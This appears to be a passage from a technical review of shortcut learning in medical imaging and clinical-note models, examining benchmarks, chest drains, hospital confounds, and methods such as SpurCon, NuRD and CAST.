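In both cases, accuracy was above 99% with both halves visible, and Cramér's V between the top picture and the label was 1. Yet one network had learned to recognise clothes, while the other had learned nothing useful about them. The difference also depends on the type of network, so the same feature can harm one model but not another.

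The boundary is probably less sharp than this experiment suggests. *Beyond Distribution Shift* itself includes a pair with a very easy spurious feature, a white patch. Accuracy on the core feature in that pair averaged 69% and varied widely between runs. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learned the core features more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The networks also retained the spurious feature after they had fully learned the core ones.

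Demographic attributes seem fairly easy to predict from X-rays. In Askari and Golnari's experiments, linear classifiers trained on the same three sets of CheXpert features diagnosed disease with an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. Sex was therefore easier to predict than disease, and race was about as easy. The comparison is rough because errors in the disease labels also lower the AUROC for disease. But it suggests that a model could use sex as a shortcut on CheXpert if that helped, and that the main thing missing is a correlation between sex and "No Finding".

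### When is an attribute spurious?

Age meets all the conditions for a shortcut. It is visible in the X-ray, and in CheXpert it correlates with "No Finding" and with individual diseases. Mottez and colleagues found an enlarged heart in 15.4% of images from older patients and 10.3% from younger ones, and fluid around the lungs in 43.7% and 37.4%. However, much of this correlation is real, because older people do have more heart and lung disease, and a doctor reading an unclear X-ray would reasonably take age into account.

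In the formula, an attribute is spurious if its attribute term changes between the training data and the place where people use the model. For a real risk factor, part of the term stays the same, and a model that ignored it would make worse predictions, but the rest can still change. The link between age and a clear X-ray may be weaker in an emergency department, where young patients arrive with injuries and infections, than in a screening programme. Whether an attribute is spurious therefore depends on the disease and on where people will use the model, and a correlation computed within one hospital's images can't establish it.

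In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat the effect of an attribute as the sum of a biological part, which may improve predictions, and a shortcut part. They call the effect a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides how much improvement counts as considerable, so two hospitals could classify the same model differently.

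Even a real relation causes errors in patients who are unusual for their age. In the earlier example, an X-ray appearance left a 50% chance of being healthy. Suppose age moves this chance to 80% for a 30-year-old and 20% for an 85-year-old. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model calls every 30-year-old with this appearance healthy and every 85-year-old with it ill. It is right 80% of the time instead of 50%, but it misses every ill 30-year-old and raises a false alarm for every healthy 85-year-old.

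If the groups included age, worst-group accuracy (WGA) would penalise a model for relying on age, just as it penalises reliance on the background in Waterbirds. The worst-group objective protects against every possible mix of groups, including one that hardly any hospital will ever see, in which most young patients are ill and most old ones are healthy. A low score for ill young patients may still be a good reason to change a model, since missing their disease harms them, but it isn't evidence that the link between age and disease is spurious.

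Brown and colleagues regard race as a social construct and treat its link with disease as akin to a spurious correlation. Yet the higher rate of enlarged hearts among Black patients at Stanford might well recur at other American hospitals if it comes from social conditions found across the country. The correlation would then be stable, and the objection to using it for diagnosis would be moral or based on doubt about its causes. Gichoya and colleagues' results don't settle whether diagnostic models use this correlation, because a model can encode race without using it. Testing for use requires changing how much the model encodes race and observing the effect on its errors.

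## What happens when groups are defined by treatment devices or by hospital?

Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. The drain is easy to see on later X-rays, and patients who have one are much more likely to have a pneumothorax. But because the drain is a sign of treatment rather than of the disease itself, a model that relies on it will find patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

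Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing network that recognised 14 conditions about as well as the best published model, and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

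These figures are slightly inconsistent. If cases with and without drains were compared with the same negative images, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would imply that only about 60% of cases had drains. However, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the share of cases with drains.

Of the network's positive calls, 90% were right for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. Part of this second gap probably arises because there were fewer cases without drains. Even if a network recognised both kinds equally well, having the same number of false alarms but a quarter as many true cases would lower the share of correct positive calls from 90% to about 69%.

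### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several distinct kinds of case, the dataset doesn't record the kind, and a good overall score conceals poor results on one kind. A worst-group benchmark can't detect this because it can score only the groups its attributes define.

The researchers examined four causes: shortcuts, rarity, subtle visual signs and poor labels. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUROC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the degenerative cases were originally labelled abnormal, so poor labels may explain much of that gap.

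The researchers describe three ways to find hidden groups:

- **Listing them in advance.** Experts decide which kinds of case matter and label the test set accordingly. They can miss a kind that nobody thought of.
- **Auditing errors.** An expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the drains came to light. Rare kinds are easy to overlook.
- **Clustering.** A program sorts the test images by the network's internal features, and an expert examines the clusters with the most errors.

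Clustering worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It didn't work for metal hardware, which was about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

### Drains and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies found that chest X-ray models recognise some diseases better in one sex than the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Follow-up work ruled out breast shadows as the reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) then traced much of the gap for pneumothorax to chest drains.

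Researchers trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using one image per patient and equal numbers of each sex, and set aside the images with drain labels for testing. In both collections, the networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains. This held for men and women, and for patients with and without the disease.

Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. Among those with a pneumothorax, the rate was about 50% for both. A model that used nothing but the drain would have an AUROC of

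½ + ½ · (rate among positives − rate among negatives),

which is 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. It would serve men worse without using their sex at all.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the test set but kept the same networks. AUROC differed significantly between men and women with CheXpert's natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when both sexes had equal drain rates (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains cause a large part of the gap, though it doesn't prove that the remaining gap is zero. The best and worst clusters of patients also differed in their other diseases, which the researchers didn't follow up.

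The finding affects any benchmark that groups patients by sex. A low score for men can come from a device that men have more often than women, and balancing the numbers of men and women in training does not change the proportion of each sex with a drain.

Olesen and colleagues also found a possible shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Among patients without it, cables from heart monitors appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. The researchers, who aren't radiologists, labelled the cables themselves in 100 images per cluster. They didn't repeat the balancing experiment for atelectasis.

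### Where drain labels come from

Neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert comes with drain labels, so someone has to look at the images to find the drains. CheXpert's "Support Devices" label does not distinguish drains from pacemakers or any other device.

Olesen and colleagues reused drain labels that radiologists and non-experts had made for earlier projects, covering 3,543 images from ChestX-ray14 and 972 from CheXpert. In one of those projects, non-experts agreed well with experts. In another, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discarded images on which the labellers disagreed, which probably removed many images with hard-to-see drains. The ChestX-ray14 labels cover only patients with a pneumothorax, so they can define only two of the four groups.

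Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found chest drains in 80% of their pneumothorax cases in ChestX-ray14, but in the labels that Olesen and colleagues used, the rate was 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. The group without drains would therefore make up 20% of pneumothorax cases by the first count and more than half by the second. Different samples may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

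A cheaper method is to label a few images by hand and let a program label the rest. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, do this without training a new network:

1. An expert picks 20 images with the attribute and 20 without it, half of them from each label.
2. An existing image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers average the lists for each attribute value.
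3. Every other image receives the attribute value whose average it resembles more.

On CheXpert, where the attribute was any support device, this method had an AUROC of 0.973, but the group sizes suggest that it was less accurate than this score implies. According to CheXpert's own labels, 690 training and validation images showed a pneumothorax and no device. The method put only 307 images in that group, so it must have moved at least 383 of the 690, more than half, into the group with devices. CheXpert's own labels contain errors too, so the method may sometimes have been right. But even a small error rate in a large group can add enough mislabeled images to a small group to outnumber the correct ones, and here the small group contains the patients whom the benchmark is supposed to protect.

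### SpurCon on X-rays and skin lesions

SpurCon is also a training method. It keeps the image network fixed and trains a small additional network to rearrange its features, pushing apart images with different diagnoses and pulling together images with the same diagnosis. The pull is strongest for two images of the same patient that differ only in the device, such as a collapsed lung before and after a doctor inserts the drain. A linear classifier then makes the diagnosis.

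For CheXpert, Nadir and colleagues compared pneumothorax with "No Finding". In the training set, about 98% of the healthy patients had no device and about 98% of the patients with a pneumothorax had one. The test set holds only 7% of all images but about 65% of the images of healthy patients with devices, so that devices would be equally common in healthy and ill patients there. This split strengthened the correlation in the training set.

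The second medical dataset, ISIC 2020, contains 32,692 pictures of skin lesions. The task is to recognise malignant ones, and the attribute is whether the picture includes a ruler. The table compares SpurCon with JTT and with two simple classifiers that use the same fixed features. One of these classifiers gives more weight to rare groups.

| Method | CheXpert WGA | CheXpert AUROC | ISIC WGA | ISIC average accuracy | ISIC AUROC |
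|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 0.690 | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, weighted | 71.0% | 0.888 | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
| JTT | 57.3% | 0.787 | 51.0% | 91.4% | 0.872 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |

The simple classifier's WGA of 0% is little evidence that it relied on rulers. Only 115 of the 6,345 lesions in the ISIC test set are malignant, so calling every lesion benign gives the same scores as the classifier, an average accuracy of 98.2% and a WGA of 0%. The correlation between rulers and malignancy is also weak, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 in the training and validation data. The classifier still ranked lesions slightly better than SpurCon did, as measured by AUROC. Its main problem was a decision threshold too high for a rare disease.

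The simple classifier's AUROC on CheXpert was also poor, as would be expected if it relied on devices, since devices and diagnosis were unrelated in the test set. Weighting the rare groups raised WGA from 35.6% to 71.0%, and SpurCon's more elaborate training added two points. The comparison with JTT is less informative because JTT used a network trained on everyday photographs, while the other three methods used one trained on medical images.

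Errors in the attribute labels reduce the benefit. When the researchers flipped another 20% of the program's ruler labels, SpurCon's WGA on ISIC fell from 65.0% to 54.7%, which is lower than the weighted classifier's score with the original labels. The smallest ISIC test group has only 27 images, so all these scores are imprecise.

### Hospitals and COVID-19

X-rays can carry marks specific to a hospital, such as the metal tokens in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. These marks do the most harm when researchers take ill and healthy patients from different places.

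Many early models for detecting COVID-19 had training data of this kind. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images came from ChestX-ray14. Source and diagnosis matched perfectly, so two of the four groups were empty. GroupDRO and reweighting can't help here because the empty groups have no examples to give more weight to.

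The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative sets came from the same region and were published by the same research team. These networks also did well on their own data and badly elsewhere. One of the Spanish sets came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they covered different periods. These differences may have been enough for the networks to tell the sets apart.

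DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. Performance also didn't improve when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in their X-rays, so a difference in the definition of "positive" didn't cause the drop.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers then mapped which parts of each image most influenced the predictions. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predictions moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, apparently because the sources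 positioned patients differently.

Testing at another hospital, the usual check for such shortcuts, misses some of them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals too, and the difference in positioning existed in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a model can improve its predictions at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

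### Mixing two hospitals on purpose

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deliberately combined sources, as the COVID-19 datasets had done by accident. In their training set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. They reversed these proportions in their test set of 400 images. They also made the two diagnoses equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

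A model that predicted from the hospital alone would score 90% on data like the training set and 10% on the test set. ERM scored 89% and 37%. A score this far below 50% is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a model that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

Their own method, NuRD, starts from a part of the image that can't show pneumonia, here a narrow border outside the lungs. It works in two steps:

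1. Give each training image the weight p(y) / p(y | z), where y is the diagnosis and z is the border. After weighting, the border no longer predicts the diagnosis.
2. Train a network on the weighted images, with a penalty if its features still carry information about the border.

If z were the hospital, a pneumonia image from MIMIC-CXR would get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a healthy one 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each image from a rare group would count nine times as much as one from a common group. Image borders vary too much to define ordinary groups, since nearly every image would be its own group.

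NuRD scored 61% on the reversed test set, well above ERM's 37% but not far above guessing. In a later, similar experiment, *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) reports 65.3% for ERM and 81.7% for NuRD with the hospital as z. NuRD scored up to 78.7% when it used deliberately damaged copies of each image instead of the hospital. The large difference between ERM's two scores shows that results depend heavily on details of the set-up, so they are comparable only within one experiment.

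### CXRMultisite

CXRMultisite is SubpopBench's version of this dataset. Yang and colleagues made two changes that alter what it tests. They didn't balance the diagnoses, so only 1.7% of the images show pneumonia. They also split the images at random, so the hospital predicts the diagnosis as well in the test set as in training. Using the hospital as a shortcut therefore raises average accuracy. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images.

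The published description must be wrong that most of the healthy patients come from CheXpert. The largest training group, which must be the healthy patients from the main hospital, has 299,089 images, but CheXpert has only 224,316 in total. The description probably swaps the two hospitals, which would make the pneumonia rate about 13% in CheXpert and about 0.2% in MIMIC-CXR.

The term "healthy" is also misleading. The benchmark has about 391,000 images without pneumonia, but SubpopBench's versions of the two collections contain only about 165,000 images labeled "No Finding". Most of the "healthy" patients must therefore have some other abnormality.

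The scores are also a problem. In the main results, where methods have no attributes, eight of the 17 methods have a WGA between 50.0% and 50.2%, including ERM at 50.1%. The best method listed, classifier retraining (CRT), scores 61.8%. CRT is a form of last-layer retraining that balances the classes.

For the two settings in which some attributes are available, the paper's summaries contradict its detailed results. ERM's WGA is again 50.1% in the summaries, but it is 0.0% in the detailed results. The detailed figure is more believable because it fits the other scores. The table compares the detailed results for two methods, in the setting with attributes only for validation, with two simple rules. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two diagnoses, and group-balanced accuracy gives all four groups equal weight.

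| | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Group-balanced accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: call everyone healthy | 98.3% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| ERM | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule: judge by hospital alone | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| GroupDRO, with the diagnoses as groups | 90.2% | 90.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% |

ERM matches the first rule, and GroupDRO matches the second almost exactly. The easiest way for GroupDRO to recognise more pneumonia was to use the hospital as a cue. Its balanced accuracy rose by 40 points, but it still failed completely on the worst group.

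Using attributes in training helped somewhat. In the detailed results, the best method then reached a WGA of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points over three runs, even though the researchers chose models by test score in this setting. The summary, however, lists a top score of 65.2% for the same setting. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the rise from 50.1% to 61.8% in the main results is poor evidence that any method overcomes a hospital shortcut.

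### Which attributes become shortcuts?

CXRMultisite tests one attribute at one strength. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) compared several attributes using MRI scans from more than 900 patients with breast cancer. The networks predicted whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour.

For each attribute, all the training slices with tumours came from patients with one value, and all those without tumours came from patients with another. For ethnicity, for example, the tumour slices came from white patients and the others from Asian patients. The validation set had the same perfect correlation, but the test set was a random selection of patients. The ranges below cover two types of network.

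| Attribute linked to tumours | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 71–75% | 77–79% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52–55% |
| Picture upside down | 100% | 52% |

All five correlations were perfect, but only the last two left the networks performing little better than chance. Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients and got the same result. People can't tell by eye which magnet produced a scan, so a radiologist looking through the images wouldn't have found this shortcut.

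The type of surgery had little or no effect, while ethnicity and menopause had a moderate one. The training sets differed in size, which may account for a few points. The results are consistent with Murali and colleagues' finding that a correlated attribute does the most harm when it is easier to learn than the real evidence. They also suggest that scanners deserve at least as much attention as demographic attributes, although a weak effect of ethnicity in breast MRI doesn't imply a weak effect of race in chest X-rays.

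### Chosen and natural correlations

CXRMultisite and SpurBreast are semi-synthetic benchmarks, made of real images that researchers selected to create a particular correlation. Selecting the images allowed Puli and colleagues to reverse the correlation and see accuracy fall below chance, and Won and colleagues to compare attributes at the same correlation strength. Neither experiment would be possible with unselected hospital images.

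The drawback is that whoever builds the benchmark must choose how strong the correlation is. Nothing about pneumonia makes 90% the right figure, and a method that does best at 90% may not do best at 60%. Hospitals also differ in many ways at once. Stanford and Boston have different scanners and patients, process images differently, and have radiologists who write reports differently, so a low score can't show which difference a model used. Extreme correlations do occur in practice, as the COVID-19 datasets show, but mainly when people combine collections. In those cases, the best remedy is to collect better data.

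Drains have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The correlation arises from ordinary treatment, and failure on the group without drains would harm real patients. But few images have drain labels, the labels are inconsistent, and drains also correlate with other factors, such as how ill the patient is.

Researchers can look for natural shortcuts without attribute labels. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the lungs in X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and trained networks on what was left. Even when they blacked out a whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUROC was at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. Networks trained on complete images also did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

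Some of this may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can be visible outside the covered area. That explanation fits pneumonia less well, because it is a disease of the lungs themselves. When the researchers covered the part of eye photographs that doctors use to diagnose glaucoma, the networks' performance fell to roughly chance level, as it should without a shortcut. This method can show that a shortcut probably exists, but it can't identify the attribute involved, so it can't be used to define groups for a benchmark.

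A better benchmark for drains would need radiologists to label only the test set, because researchers can train models on the other images as they are, with the natural correlation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues make this point about all three of their methods for finding hidden groups, and one radiologist was enough to label the drains in their study.

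## How are groups defined in clinical notes?

Researchers can group clinical notes by patient demographics, demographic words or documentation habits. Patient demographics, such as sex or type of insurance, come from the hospital's records. Demographic words, such as "Caucasian" or "husband", come from the text and may not match the records, since a note about a man may mention his wife and a note about a Black patient may never mention race. Documentation habits are the templates, headings and stock phrases that staff use. They are the closest counterpart in text to the metal tokens in X-rays, because they depend on how a hospital's staff work and models can use them as shortcuts.

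### How MIMICNotes works

MIMICNotes, SubpopBench's dataset of clinical notes, uses a demographic attribute, the patient's sex. The task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital, using only notes from the first 48 hours. Yang and colleagues turn each patient's notes into 5,000 numbers, one for each of the most frequent words. Each number is a TF-IDF score (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is high for a word that is common in this patient's notes but rare in other patients' notes. In its basic form,

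TF-IDF(w, d) = (number of times w appears in d) · ln(N / n(w)),

where d is one patient's notes, N is the number of patients, and n(w) is the number of patients whose notes contain the word w. Suppose that "intubated" appears in the notes of 1,000 out of 10,000 patients, and three times in the notes of one of them. That patient's score is 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9. A word that appears in everyone's notes scores 0, though many programs add a constant so that it keeps a small weight.

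A small three-layer neural network then predicts death from the 5,000 scores. Yang and colleagues use BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, for the benchmark's other text datasets, but they considered MIMICNotes simple enough to do without it.

The dataset has 16,149 training stays, 3,229 validation stays and 6,460 test stays. The largest training group has 8,359 stays and the smallest has 676. Just under 10% of the patients died and about 57% were men, so the largest group must be men who survived and the smallest is almost certainly women who died. That would leave about 860 men who died and 6,250 women who survived. A test set with the same proportions would have about 270 women who died, more than twice the number of images in CheXpert's smallest test group.

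Grouping by ethnicity would have produced much smaller groups. In the study that MIMICNotes copies, only 3.4% of patients were Hispanic, and 10.3% of those died. That is about 90 deaths, and a quarter of them, about 23, would be in the test set.

### What word scores leave out

The scores ignore word order, so "stable, not septic" and "septic, not stable" give the network the same input. The scores also can't show whether a patient was getting better or worse over the two days, and they preserve a template only through the words it contains. MIMICNotes therefore can't test whether a model misreads negation or relies on a note's layout.

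Results on MIMICNotes also provide little evidence about how methods such as last-layer retraining work on a pretrained network, because the small network used there is not pretrained. They may not carry over to a language model trained on millions of notes.

### The study that MIMICNotes copies

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) used 25,879 MIMIC-III stays longer than 48 hours. They left out discharge summaries, which would have revealed the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.85 with age, race, sex and insurance added.

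The model had a higher error rate for women than for men, and a much higher one for patients with public insurance than for those with private insurance. The 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap in either comparison. But each group includes all patients with one attribute value, whether or not they died, so its error rate depends on its death rate. A model that predicted survival for everyone would have an error rate equal to the death rate, and patients with public insurance died more often.

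A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues used 4,214 notes to predict whether psychiatric patients at a New England hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. This time, patients with private insurance had the higher error rate and also had more readmissions. The difference between the sexes wasn't significant. In MIMICNotes, the group sizes imply that women died slightly more often than men, which might explain a small part of the gap between them.

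MIMICNotes avoids this problem by separating patients who died from those who survived, so it measures something different from the disparity that inspired it. A model could have equal error rates for men and women and still miss most of the deaths in both groups.

Differences in death rates don't fully explain why error rates differ between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), an earlier study of the same patients by Chen and others, compared five ethnic groups. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate and patients classed as "Other" had the highest. Across the ethnic groups, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. Some combinations of ethnicity and disease include few people, so the highest and lowest rates are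 uncertain.

The study also divides a group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that the best possible model would still make with the available information. Bias comes from a model too simple for the real pattern, and variance comes from learning on a limited sample. More training data reduces variance, and error rates fell for every ethnic group as the training set grew. Noise falls only if researchers measure something new about the patients. If the notes contain less information about some patients' prospects than about others', no training method can equalise the error rates without making the model worse for somebody. A low score for one group therefore does not by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut.

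### Language models trained on notes

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested a language model on a wider range of tasks. They took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, trained it further on the MIMIC-III notes, and used its features for 57 predictions. One was death in hospital. The other 56 covered 28 diagnoses or sets of diagnoses, each predicted once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note.

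For each task, they compared patient groups on recall, the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. Each of these is the accuracy of one group in a worst-group benchmark. Among the tasks with a statistically significant gap, the table shows how many had better results for the patients named. For insurance and ethnicity, the comparison is with whichever other group differed most.

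| Patients | Better recall | Better specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 tasks | 16 of 20 tasks |
| Medicare | 28 of 33 | 3 of 48 |
| Private insurance | 1 of 15 | 39 of 40 |
| Hispanic | 0 of 7 | 20 of 20 |
| Black | 1 of 5 | 2 of 11 |

The model had better recall but worse specificity for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. For privately insured and Hispanic patients, recall was worse and specificity was better. A shared decision threshold produces this pattern when the model gives one set of patients higher probabilities of disease than another. The model seems simply worse for Black patients, since both measures were usually lower. However, five significant gaps aren't many more than the roughly three expected by chance from 57 tests at the usual 5% level, if each test is a simple comparison of two groups.

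Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove information about sex from the model. They trained a second network to predict the patient's sex from the features, and trained the language model to make that prediction harder. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A classifier trained afterwards could still extract demographic information from the features.

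The researchers also had the models fill in a word for a man or a woman in sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction", and measured how much naming the condition changed the probability of each word. The difference between the sexes was significant for two of eight topics in SciBERT and for seven in the version trained on clinical notes, where the probabilities usually shifted towards men. The researchers attribute this to the notes having more male than female patients for most of the conditions. That can't be the whole reason, because the probabilities also shifted towards men for mental illness, where 51.6% of the patients were women.

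### Race in notes that don't mention it

Models can predict a patient's race from clinical notes even after demographic words are deleted. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Write It Like You See It*, using nursing notes from about 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,000 at Columbia University's hospital in New York. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", along with neighbourhoods and area codes in the Columbia notes, and trained models to distinguish Black from White patients. The best AUROC was 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia.

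Some of the remaining clues were diseases that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write down. Words such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women, compared with 50% of married Black women. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-III only to 0.73, so the information is spread over many words.

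Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten notes each, and 54% of the guesses were right. They conclude that people can't do what the models can, but the comparison is unfair to the physicians. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had classified wrongly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would also have been right about half the time.

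To test whether the hidden information could do harm, the researchers simulated biased treatment decisions. They took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly assigned half of them a condition, and set a lower treatment rate for the Black patients who had it. A model trained on these decisions, without being given race, recommended treatment less often for Black patients. The recommendation rates differed by about 3 percentage points when the treatment rates differed by 10, and by nearly 10 points when the treatment rates differed by 30. Worst-group accuracy wouldn't reveal this harm if the biased decisions were used as the correct labels, because a model that copied the bias would count as accurate.

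### Habits of documentation

What nurses wrote about skin gives a clue to the patient's race but also reflects their documentation habits, and the two are hard to separate. Markowitz, in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, found similar differences in 1.8 million notes from a large American hospital. Physicians wrote more about emotions in women and more about bodily diagnoses in men.

Caregivers also differ in how they write notes. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes how a model can learn a caregiver's writing style instead of the patient's condition. If a doctor with a distinctive style sees the sickest patients, that style will predict death at the doctor's hospital but not at others. The paper proposes generating versions of each note as if other caregivers had written it, so that style no longer predicts the outcome.

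A model can pick up a stock phrase even when the answer is stated in the text. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, demonstrated this with MIMIC-CXR reports, using a method called BEE that looks for shortcuts in a classifier's weights:

1. An existing language model turns each report into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier learns to predict "No Finding" from them. Its weights for each label start out as the numbers for the label's name.
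2. The same language model turns phrases from the reports into numbers, after a filter has removed phrases related to the labels themselves.
3. The method ranks the remaining phrases by how much closer they are to the weights for one label than to those for the other.

The phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" were linked to the label "No Finding". Radiologists name any disease they find, but when they find none, they often write that the examination showed nothing wrong. Adding "chest examination" to every report raised recall by 2.1% for "No Finding" and lowered it by 2.2% for reports with a finding. The classifier also assigned "No Finding" to an invented sentence saying that both the examination and the radiograph showed signs of disease.

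The effect is small, and adding an unrelated phrase would show how much of it comes from these particular words. The task is also rather artificial, because a program already derives the "No Finding" label from the report and a hospital doesn't need a second model to predict it. But the experiment has an advantage over most tests with X-rays, because the researchers could add the suspected shortcut to every example without changing the correct label.

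### Suppressing artefacts inside the model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to stop language models from using such habits. Their data are 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, and the task is to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, which happened in 3.7% of cases. Their method, CAST, works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features, learns 8,192 features from one layer of a clinical language model. At most 64 are active for any word or part of a word.
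2. A second language model reads the ten passages in which each feature is most active and decides what the feature represents. It does this three times. A feature counts as an artefact only if all three runs link it to formatting or to the removal of personal details, and none links it to mortality.
3. The researchers subtract the artefact features from the layer's activity and train the later layers to predict death.

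If h is the layer's activity at one position in the text, zⱼ is the strength of feature j there and wⱼ is its direction, the later layers receive

h − Σⱼ zⱼ·wⱼ,

where the sum covers only the artefact features. Everything else passes through unchanged.

The researchers compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with input removal, which deletes the identified artefacts from the text before training. They used two language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer (which reads longer passages), and chose features from layer 8 or layer 11. The table gives the AUROC for each combination with the standard type of autoencoder.

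| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Input removal | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

CAST improved the AUROC in three of four cases, or two of four with another type of autoencoder. Input removal nearly matched CAST in one case but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the other three.

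CAST's largest gains were in the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With features from layer 11 of Clinical-Longformer, F1 rose from 0.176 to 0.279 at a decision threshold of 0.5. With thresholds tuned for each model on validation data, F1 rose only from 0.329 to 0.341. Most of the apparent gain therefore arose because 0.5 was a poor threshold for the fine-tuned model.

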